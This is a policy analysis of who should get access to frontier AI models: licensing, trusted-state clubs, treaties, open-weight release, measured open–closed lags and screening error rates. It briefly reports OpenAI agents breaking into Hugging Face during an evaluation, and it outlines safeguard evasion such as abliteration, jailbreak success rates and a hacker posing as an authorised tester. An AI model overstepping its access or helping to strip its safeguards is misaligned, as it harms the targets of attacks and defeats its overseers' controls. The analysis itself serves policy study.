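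Large companies may also benefit from rules that burden their smaller rivals. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that big developers saw drafts of the August framework and suggested changes, while open-source developers were largely left out. Companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework and avoid a review, but they can't tell how close they are to the threshold. A coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, which would fix most of this problem at almost no cost.

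RUSI is more worried about government gaining undue influence over developers than the reverse. Without a common standard, each developer negotiates with the government alone. Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse anything because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk earlier in the year. A developer that cooperates may get contracts and a place among the trusted partners. Officials could use this leverage for purposes unrelated to safety, and an approval power without published criteria would increase it.

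The hardest objection to accommodate in a licensing system is about how models are built. Chatham House points out that restricting a model just before release does not slow the frontier or control how companies develop it. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal evaluation, so a rule about release would not have applied. In his November proposal, Amodei responds to this objection by extending government power to training, as Anderljung and colleagues had considered in 2023.

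After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and did not restart one large run until 28 August, when it had met new security requirements. OpenAI wrote those requirements and decided for itself when it had met them. Under a training licence, an agency would make that decision, and it would need staff who can judge, while a model is still in training, how dangerous it will become.

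## The case for sharing access among countries

American companies build most of the models that governments want to restrict. When the US government decides who may use one, it also decides what a Norwegian power company can use to check its own software, although Norwegians have no vote on the decision. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, estimated that the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. They thought that other countries may fall behind in their economies and defences if they avoid American and Chinese models, but that if they rely on them, they can lose access at short notice or find that the supplier keeps the best abilities for itself.

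Governments that want a share of access disagree about how widely to spread it. Some would accept an arrangement limited to states that trust each other, while others want one that any country can join.

### A club of trusted states

The G7 leaders met at Evian days after the American directive cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. According to diplomats cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026), delegates talked with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners". The partners could be countries or companies, and the choice matters a good deal because the French government could presumably pass its access on to a regional hospital, while a French bank would have no reason to.

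At that point no European bank had access to Mythos. The EU had lost the access Anthropic offered earlier in June and was still seeking access so it could study the model's capabilities.

The G7 leaders' statement does not mention trusted partners or access to models. Its one paragraph on frontier AI covers the work that the leaders assigned to finance officials and cyber experts. In a passage on energy supplies, the leaders call on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but they do not extend this call to software.

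Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, wanted to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and attackers, but argued that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He described a platform that a group of democracies would build to set common standards and share security lessons, with their ministers finalising the work in September. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, wrote in July that Macron expected progress within weeks on broadening access to American models. Bitter also mentioned reports of a US-led coalition built around a trusted-partner programme.

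The original proposal was an exemption from a ban that Washington lifted on 30 June. Lifting the ban removed the urgency but did not settle who would get the next restricted model. Since then, "trusted partner" has mostly come to mean a status that lets companies use the most advanced models before the public can. Companies badly want this status, but the rules for getting it are unclear, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. Conner lists as another open question whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

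Even Britain's access to new models has been insecure. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October report in the Telegraph that the Trump administration had dropped a request to developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. Britain is a Five Eyes member with perhaps the most experienced testing institute, yet for a while its access depended on a request that its government had no say in. Other countries were affected too. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said that many of them wanted to learn from the institute after it tested Mythos, as ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reports. She added that working with them should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States.

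In August the Five Eyes security ministers compared lessons from each country's AI emergency exercises. Their promise of timely access to frontier models is vague, because the text published by the Australian Department of Home Affairs sets no date and does not commit the United States to share a model with the other four countries. The ministers who made the promise run home affairs and interior security, but it was the US Commerce Department that used export controls in June.

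### Why keep the club small

The main argument for sharing access to a frontier model among a club of countries is joint defence. Banks in Frankfurt and New York run much of the same software and send each other money, so an attacker who breaks into one has a better chance against the other. If defenders in both countries have the model, they can divide up the work of checking the code, warn each other about flaws and release their patches together.

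A small club can also enforce its conditions. Its members already extradite criminals to one another and share intelligence, so there is some reason to trust their promises to vet users and keep logs. The club can threaten to expel a member that breaks the rules, and that member would lose a lot.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each member state has a 2% chance a year of letting the model reach an attacker, through a corrupt official or a hacked ministry. With seven members, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 13%. With 30 it is 45%, and with all 193 members of the UN it is 98%. The real chances would be neither equal nor independent, and a large group would probably include some members with much weaker security.

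This calculation includes only the downsides of adding a member. Every country outside the club has systems that nobody is checking with the best available model, and an attacker who can't get into the Frankfurt bank directly may get in through a supplier in one of those countries.

The political objection to a club is that it divides the world into countries with access and those without. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, cites a 2024 UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that belonged to none of the major initiatives on AI governance. It would be hard to ask those countries to respect restrictions on models they have never been allowed to use. Bitter makes a related point about the G7, whose framework excludes China and so has a weak claim to represent everyone.

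Members could soften the division by sharing patches with everyone and publishing the entry requirements, so that other countries know what they must do to join. The members' dependence on the United States, which can change its mind about any of them, is much harder to fix.

### Cooperation open to every country

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in July, has the widest membership of any forum in this debate. But it has no models to share and cannot order a developer to share one. On access, it can at most bring together the countries that want models and the two that mostly control them.

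On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and that the UN's scientific panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted states to use both to agree on common methods of evaluating and verifying risks.

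Even a multilateral agreement reached quickly, in a year, would be slow relative to AI progress, because the length of tasks that models can complete has been growing about tenfold a year.

When delegates in Barbados discussed access, they mostly meant computing power. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), they proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country could have a basic level of computing. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted each country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A regional pool would help a university adapt an existing model to a local language, but none of these proposals would give anyone a restricted model, so they would not help a Barbadian bank find the flaws that Mythos can find.

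China's offer comes closer to providing the models themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* that on the last day of the Evian summit, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation, while China was also offering cheap or free models. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the organisation.

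For a poor country, free models with open weights have a clear advantage over anything the G7 discussed, because the country needs nobody's approval to use them and, once it has downloaded a model, neither Beijing nor Washington can switch it off. It can also keep its citizens' data at home. As an example of how much this can matter, Stauffacher describes how attacks on large data centres in the Gulf during fighting in June 2026 caused failures in banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

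Even a free model needs chips, electricity and engineers to run it. Stauffacher points out that about a third of humanity is offline, and that donated hardware is useless without power and people to operate it. China could also withhold its next model, so a country that relies on Chinese open models is sure of keeping only the versions it already has. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that open models were more than six months behind the best closed ones in late 2025, which is a long delay for defenders who need a head start.

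Stan's description of the split between the American and Chinese offers as structural seems too strong, at least for now. Kenya supported the G7 leaders' statement and belongs to the international network of testing institutes, but neither tie prevents it from downloading a Chinese model. The split would become structural if one side made exclusivity a condition.

### The Paris Call

Macron hosted the next attempt at a wider agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and says the declaration was still open to new signatures. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one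 of the companies, Sakana AI. The wording was apparently not fully settled either, since the Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, but Canada's copy does not.

Signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent testing "where appropriate". They also committed to mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments promised whistleblowers a confidential channel. The signatories were more tentative about incidents, agreeing to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

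The Call does not promise access to any model. A country without a testing institute would still gain something from the repository, because it could compare models using results that several governments had published in the same format. That could help it choose better among the models it is allowed to buy.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has little force. It sets no shared limits on risk, so a signatory could release almost any model without breaking it. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, and if they publish comparable results, it will be harder for Google to explain why it doesn't.

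### Certifying whole countries

Diplomats have mostly left open who would hold the models, who would admit users, and what would happen to a member that broke the rules. Researchers have tried to answer these questions in papers.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed that states create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. The organisation would then examine each state's laws and regulators, and certify the state if they met those standards. National regulators would remain responsible for certifying companies and individual models. International bodies already use a similar method to check how well countries regulate airlines and shipping and combat money laundering.

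Certified states would enforce the certificate through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop selling that country specialised chips. Certification could require states to apply these bans, because otherwise a certified state could profit by trading with a country that the others were boycotting.

Under this design, developers would keep their models and choose their users within national rules. A certificate would not entitle a country to any particular model, but it would give developers some reason to believe that a foreign customer's government can police misuse. The organisation would suspend a member by withdrawing its certificate, which would trigger the trade bans.

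That penalty would be severe for a small exporter but hard to use against the United States. Other members would have to refuse goods made with American AI, which may soon include a large share of what America sells. American companies also design most of the advanced chips, so a chip ban needs the US government's cooperation. Other countries could begin without the United States, using only import bans, but a customs officer can't tell which model helped design a car part. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a government could keep a hacking model for its armed forces without risking its certificate.

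### A narrow treaty in exchange for access

Under Stauffacher's design for ICT4Peace, states would need to agree on much less. The precedent is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments set shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left other banking rules to each country.

The top layer would be a binding treaty on loss of control over the most advanced systems and on their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Below it, states and developers would cooperate voluntarily on evaluation methods, incident reports and documentation. National governments would decide everything else, such as rules on content, data and industrial policy. The UN's scientific panel would keep the threshold for the top layer under review.

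Stauffacher would set this threshold at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations of training compute, combined with abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. He recognises that compute is becoming a weaker guide to capability, but the problem is already worse than his paper suggests. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If a model has to meet both criteria, the treaty would exclude some record-setting models, however dangerous they were. Requiring only one of the two would include them, but it would lead to many more arguments about what counts as a new level of ability.

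Stauffacher thinks most countries will reject any treaty that looks like an attempt by the leading countries to stop others from catching up. Negotiators in the Global Dialogue would therefore have to offer access in exchange for safety obligations, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for restrictions on weapons. Many developing countries feel they never received the nuclear help they were promised, so he wants AI access funded early.

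Under this proposal, too, developers would keep their frontier models. Other countries would get help adapting open models, shares in regional computing centres, and publicly funded models such as Switzerland's Apertus, whose weights, data and training methods are public. Using an open model would require no one's approval, but the members of each regional centre would presumably decide who could use its chips. Stauffacher does not say how a member would be suspended. The other members could cut off a suspended country's funding and computing time, but they could not take back weights it had already downloaded.

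The bargain is weaker than the nuclear comparison suggests. A state that joined the nuclear treaty gave up a weapon it might have built. Most countries have no prospect of training a model above Stauffacher's threshold, so they would give up little by accepting it and can't demand much in return. They may have more leverage as hosts of data centres or as customers. He also offers them adapted open models, which are no substitute for the restricted model that the Norwegian power company lacks, because the restricted model finds more flaws.

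The treaty could not work without the United States and China, because its obligations apply to their developers. Stauffacher hopes both countries would accept a threshold based on what a system can do rather than who built it. The voluntary layer needs no treaty, and the network of testing institutes has already started work on it.

### Building a frontier model together

Abecassis and colleagues, many of them at Oxford, would rather reduce the need for anyone's permission. They want "bridge powers", meaning mid-sized economies with substantial AI talent and computing, to develop a frontier model jointly. They compare this with the alternatives:

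| Strategy | How close to the frontier | Control over access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy closed models | Several months behind | Supplier can cut it off | Low at first, but dependence grows |
| Adopt open models | More than six months behind | Less foreign dependence | Low |
| Support national champions | Behind | Partial | High for each country |
| Build together | Competitive, if members pool resources | Members govern it jointly | Shared |

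The ratings are their own and naturally favour the last row, but the economic reasoning behind it is sound. Training a model costs the same whether ten million people use it or a billion, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Countries therefore save money by sharing the cost of training, and each can pay for its own use. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, on a computing cluster worth $20.6 billion. Split equally among ten members, the run would cost each of them $660 million and the cluster about $2.1 billion.

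Europe could supply the computing for a single training run of 10²⁶ operations. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, one gigafactory would finish the run in about 29 days. On the same assumptions, Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, would need about four months.

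Staying at the frontier is much harder than reaching it once, because developers also need computing power for experiments. In October 2025 the United States had computing capacity equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partners can't match American spending soon. They propose that the partners instead concentrate on general reasoning and reliability, and bet on methods that need less scale.

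They are also optimistic about talent, counting 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. But this count would include a researcher who grew up in France and now works in California, and who may not want to move back.

The partnership would hold the finished model, and its members would decide together who could use it. If they provided the model as a hosted service, they could suspend a member by cutting off its access. If every member had its own copy of the weights, suspension would block access only to future versions. Separate copies would therefore best protect a small member from being cut off, but would also make its promises hardest to enforce.

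Of the three designs, this one requires the least from Washington, since no American company has to share a model. But it still depends on the partners being able to keep buying American-designed chips, and in June the Commerce Department showed how quickly it can use its export powers. The members would also have to decide whether to admit other countries, some of which would have the same complaint about Paris and Ottawa that those governments now have about Washington.

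## The case for open release, and how long restrictions hold

Developer programmes, licences and clubs of states all let somebody decide who may use a frontier model. Supporters of open release say its main advantage is that nobody has this control once a developer publishes the weights. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. "None of them asked permission, and none of them could have rented this," Krikorian writes.

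A hospital running a downloaded model would have been unaffected when Anthropic switched off two models in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has considerable concerns about open models, but its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists this dependability among their benefits, along with private hosting and the freedom to adapt a model to a particular task.

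Open weights also let outsiders check a model without the developer's cooperation. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), US government testers downloaded a Chinese company's model and ran it on their own servers. But without an account of the training data, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model trained on the answers to a test. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

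Open models are often much cheaper to use than closed ones. AISI estimates that one long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model also made the least progress. The weights are free, but running them still takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which would fill about 3 terabytes of memory at one byte each. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, a gap Mozilla blames on poor tools.

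Krikorian compares today's closed developers to the company that once tried to control how people reached the web. Publishing weights spreads control over how people use models, but few organisations can train a leading one. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on the routing service OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

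Open models can help defenders who have not been admitted to any access programme. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend them off, according to The Decoder.

### What a developer gives up

AISI points out that when a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse that training. In abliteration, for example, a user compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it accepts, finds the pattern that separates the two, and edits the weights to remove it.

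Attackers may not need to go to that trouble. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time, while none of them worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but the government testers' results are consistent with its findings. In a joint assessment published days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, the British and American institutes also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

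A developer could instead try to publish a model that lacks the dangerous skill. Moonshot says it removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the material solved 90.5%, and the published version solved 81%. Leaving the material out therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and anyone with suitable data could restore the lost skill by training the downloaded model further.

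### Measuring the lag

If open models are years behind, restrictions on closed models can last for years. If they are weeks behind, restrictions hardly matter. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the usual formula:

lag = D − T

D is the open model's release date, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had an equal or higher score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot offered the model as a service on 23 October, 52 days later, and published the weights on 4 November, 64 days later. On 3 December it was still the best open model, so open models as a group were 93 days behind. All three figures are correct, but only the 64-day and 93-day figures describe what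 people could download. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, scored 323 and was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

The formula measures past lags, so it does not predict how long an open developer will need to reach today's frontier. In yaroslavvb's data for June, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on this measure, yet it scored nine points below Fable 5, which Anthropic had released about a week earlier. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use. Private models matter more to a government considering restrictions, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores with them earlier.

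The same formula works on a single benchmark, but the answer can be quite different. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two closed models show why:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| School competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
| Repairing software, public test | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting software in another language, private test | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
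| Building exploits | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

All three models score close to the maximum on the science and mathematics tests, so a lag calculated from either would be about zero. The software tests can still distinguish them. GLM-5.2 scores nearly as high as GPT-5.5 on the public software test but only about half as high on the private one, which no developer could have trained on. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones.

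An index averages out some of these quirks, but its makers have to choose which tests to include. The LessWrong post estimates that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. But according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. Trends can also mislead. In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a line through one set of scores to project that the lag would vanish around 3 December, but warned readers not to trust a single benchmark. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

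### How the lag varies

Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier differ by subject. Its general capability index showed an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. CAISI's measure of general capability gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an even longer lag, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A study by Lyptus Research, which The Decoder covered, measured hacking ability by the length of the tasks that models can complete.

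| What the test covers | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | Digital Watch |
| General capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| General capability | Average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Separate hacking skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Length of hacking tasks | Open models as a group | 5.7 months | The Decoder |
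| Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

AISI is less confident in its result on long attacks than in its result on separate skills, because it has fewer simulated networks for testing long attacks than short tasks for testing separate skills. A model may also stall in a long attack because it loses track of the plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

General impressions of a model can be badly misleading, as Kimi K3 shows. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of building websites when Moonshot launched it in July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months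 behind and guessed six. The British and American institutes then tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. It never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

That weakness did not last. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The open equivalent came just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and Anthropic had stronger models by then. But Anthropic was still vetting people who wanted its Mythos models, while anyone could download a model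 that did about as well on these tests.

AISI concludes that the lag between open and closed models has stayed broadly steady. The difference in ability can still grow when the lag in months is steady. If the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every T months, and open models are L months behind, closed models can complete tasks 2^(L/T) times as long as open models can. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a ratio of 1.74. At METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3.

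### How capabilities spread

Followers benefit from what the field has learned since the leader trained its model. Some of that knowledge comes from published papers and open releases, and some from staff who change jobs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer that starts six months later needs only about two-fifths as much. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142 on Epoch's index in February 2025 and took an estimated 3.3×10²⁵ operations to train. Eleven months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with an estimated 5.8×10²⁴, less than a fifth as many and below the European Union's threshold.

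Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can save a follower even more work, because the follower does not have to discover how to solve each problem by trial and error. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and similar answers alone would not prove the claim. Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled".

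The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 was so much weaker at exploits than at ordinary coding. A developer distilling a closed model can learn only from the answers it receives, and the model's safeguards block many answers about exploits. If so, restricting access both keeps attackers out and deprives imitators of training material. But scores on Moonshot's own exploit test more than doubled from K3 to K3.1 Pro within about three months, so the company evidently found another way to teach the skill or a way around the safeguards.

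Theft of the weights would eliminate the lag at once. A thief would get the model itself, without safeguards, and could take it before the developer had released it to anyone. Vetting customers does not prevent theft, because the weights are on the developer's own computers. Estimates of the lag do not include stolen models, because a state that had stolen one would be unlikely to submit it to a public ranking.

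Cheaper hardware matters mostly for small attackers and defenders. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. A criminal group that can afford to rent a server does not have to wait that long.

### What a head start buys

Suppose open models trail closed ones by six months, and a developer gives a new model only to vetted defenders for its first two months.

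| Time since the preview began | Who can use the capability |
|---|---|
| Months 0–2 | Vetted defenders |
| Months 2–6 | Anyone, through a monitored service with safeguards |
| After month 6 | Anyone, without monitoring or safeguards |

Defenders in the programme have exclusive access to the model for two months, followed by four months in which attackers have to get past its safeguards. Extending the preview to four months would not delay the open equivalent unless it also slowed imitators down. It would keep the model from attackers for longer, but also from defenders outside the programme.

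The protection depends on how many flaws are found and fixed, and on how many users install the fixes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model could find 1,000 serious flaws in common software. During the preview, the partners find 60% of them, maintainers fix 80% of those, and 90% of users install the fixes. Together, these steps remove about 43% of the flaws from the average computer, leaving 568 at month two. If the shares rise to 80%, 95% and 95% by month six, 278 flaws remain when the open model becomes available. Systems that nobody updates stay exposed to all 1,000, and programmers will have added new flaws in the meantime.

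Published security fixes can help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had added to Firefox's public code but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

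The full experiment on Firefox cost the researchers more than $100,000, and the attacks on the newest versions also needed an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. Still, both browsers get weekly updates, and an attacker who needs less than two days can attack before the next one. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release, and releasing them faster.

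Restrictions on closed models will not stop their capabilities from spreading. Chatham House says its experts have argued this about "golden eggs", valuable technologies such as models or chips that a government tries to guard. The events of 2026 support them. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos. By September, Fasano and colleagues were writing that open models of comparable ability had arrived.

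Supporters of restricted access reply that delay was the purpose. In the roughly four months before GLM-5.3 came out in August, the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A few months can be enough to fix a browser or operating system that has a large security team and automatic updates, but they are much less likely to be enough for a volunteer project whose maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

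Epoch AI notes that sceptics also doubted the delay was necessary because no cyber catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, which they considered a match for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and could monitor its use. The better test is what attackers do with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which have been available for only a few months.

These two positions are compatible, since a restriction can usefully delay the spread without stopping it. They leave open whom the restriction should exclude while it lasts. Once an open equivalent exists, there is little reason to keep a closed model from legitimate defenders, because attackers can download something similar. A restriction kept in place after that point mainly burdens the people who obey it.

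Biological weapons are a harder case for open release. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute, so six months of warning would provide much less protection. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, the same model refused none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses.

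## Whether access controls separate misuse from legitimate use

Supporters of access controls say that vetting and safeguards stop most of the harm with little burden on honest users. A criminal may be unwilling to show identification, and one who gets access anyway has to work around filters while the developer monitors their use. Critics say that attackers and defenders make the same requests, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also stop defenders. They also expect determined attackers to use resold accounts or open models instead.

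*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) supports the critics with the case of a modestly skilled hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker claimed to have permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, but none of the flags stopped him. Uren concludes that only intent distinguishes criminal hacking from legitimate security work, and that a request does not reveal intent.

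This is a single case, and both models came out before the trusted-access programmes of 2026. Those programmes try to supply the missing context by checking who the user is and what work they do, so resolving the dispute depends largely on how often the checks are wrong.

### Small error rates and a million applicants

Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply for a restricted model and 100 of them are malicious. The developer's screen catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

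| | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 |
| Honest | 19,998 | 979,902 |

Supporters can point out that screening reduces the share of malicious users from one in 10,000 applicants to about one in 196,000 of those admitted, while critics can object that it refuses 210 honest people for every attacker. Catching all 100 attackers would barely change that ratio, because honest applicants far outnumber them. For half of the refusals to be correct, the developer would have to cut wrongful refusals from 2% of honest applicants to about one in 10,500.

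A screen this inaccurate may still be worth having. If a wrongful refusal costs an honest applicant $1,000 on average, the total is about $20 million, and the screen pays for itself if each attacker it catches would have done more than $210,000 of damage. But if three-quarters of those attackers do the same damage with an open model, the screen prevents only about 24 attacks, and the break-even damage rises to about $840,000 each. The two criticisms therefore reinforce each other. Supporters would reply that damage from hacking is very uneven, and that stopping one attack on a hospital chain could save enough to cover the full $20 million.

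Individual cases also differ widely from the $1,000 average. A student can wait a week for a decision, but a water company under attack can't. A proposal in War on the Rocks would give qualified defenders logged, auditable access to full-strength cyber tools, with emergency admission during a major incident. Some people whom a developer wrongly refuses will turn to open models, where nobody monitors what they do.

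Errors also accumulate after a user is granted access. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of an honest user's requests, an agent that needs 50 requests to finish a job has a 36% chance of doing so without a block. At 0.2%, the chance is 90%.

Narrower tiers help a good deal with the base-rate problem. Suppose everyone gets an ordinary model with safeguards, and only 10,000 people, 40 of them malicious, apply for its full hacking abilities. The same screen now refuses 38 attackers and about 200 honest people, so 16% of refusals are correct. One person could review all of these refusals by hand in about three weeks, at half an hour each. The 20,000 refusals in the first example would take about 10,000 hours. The developer could also use a much stricter screen, since refusing 10% of honest applicants would affect about 1,000 people, a twentieth of the number refused in the first example.

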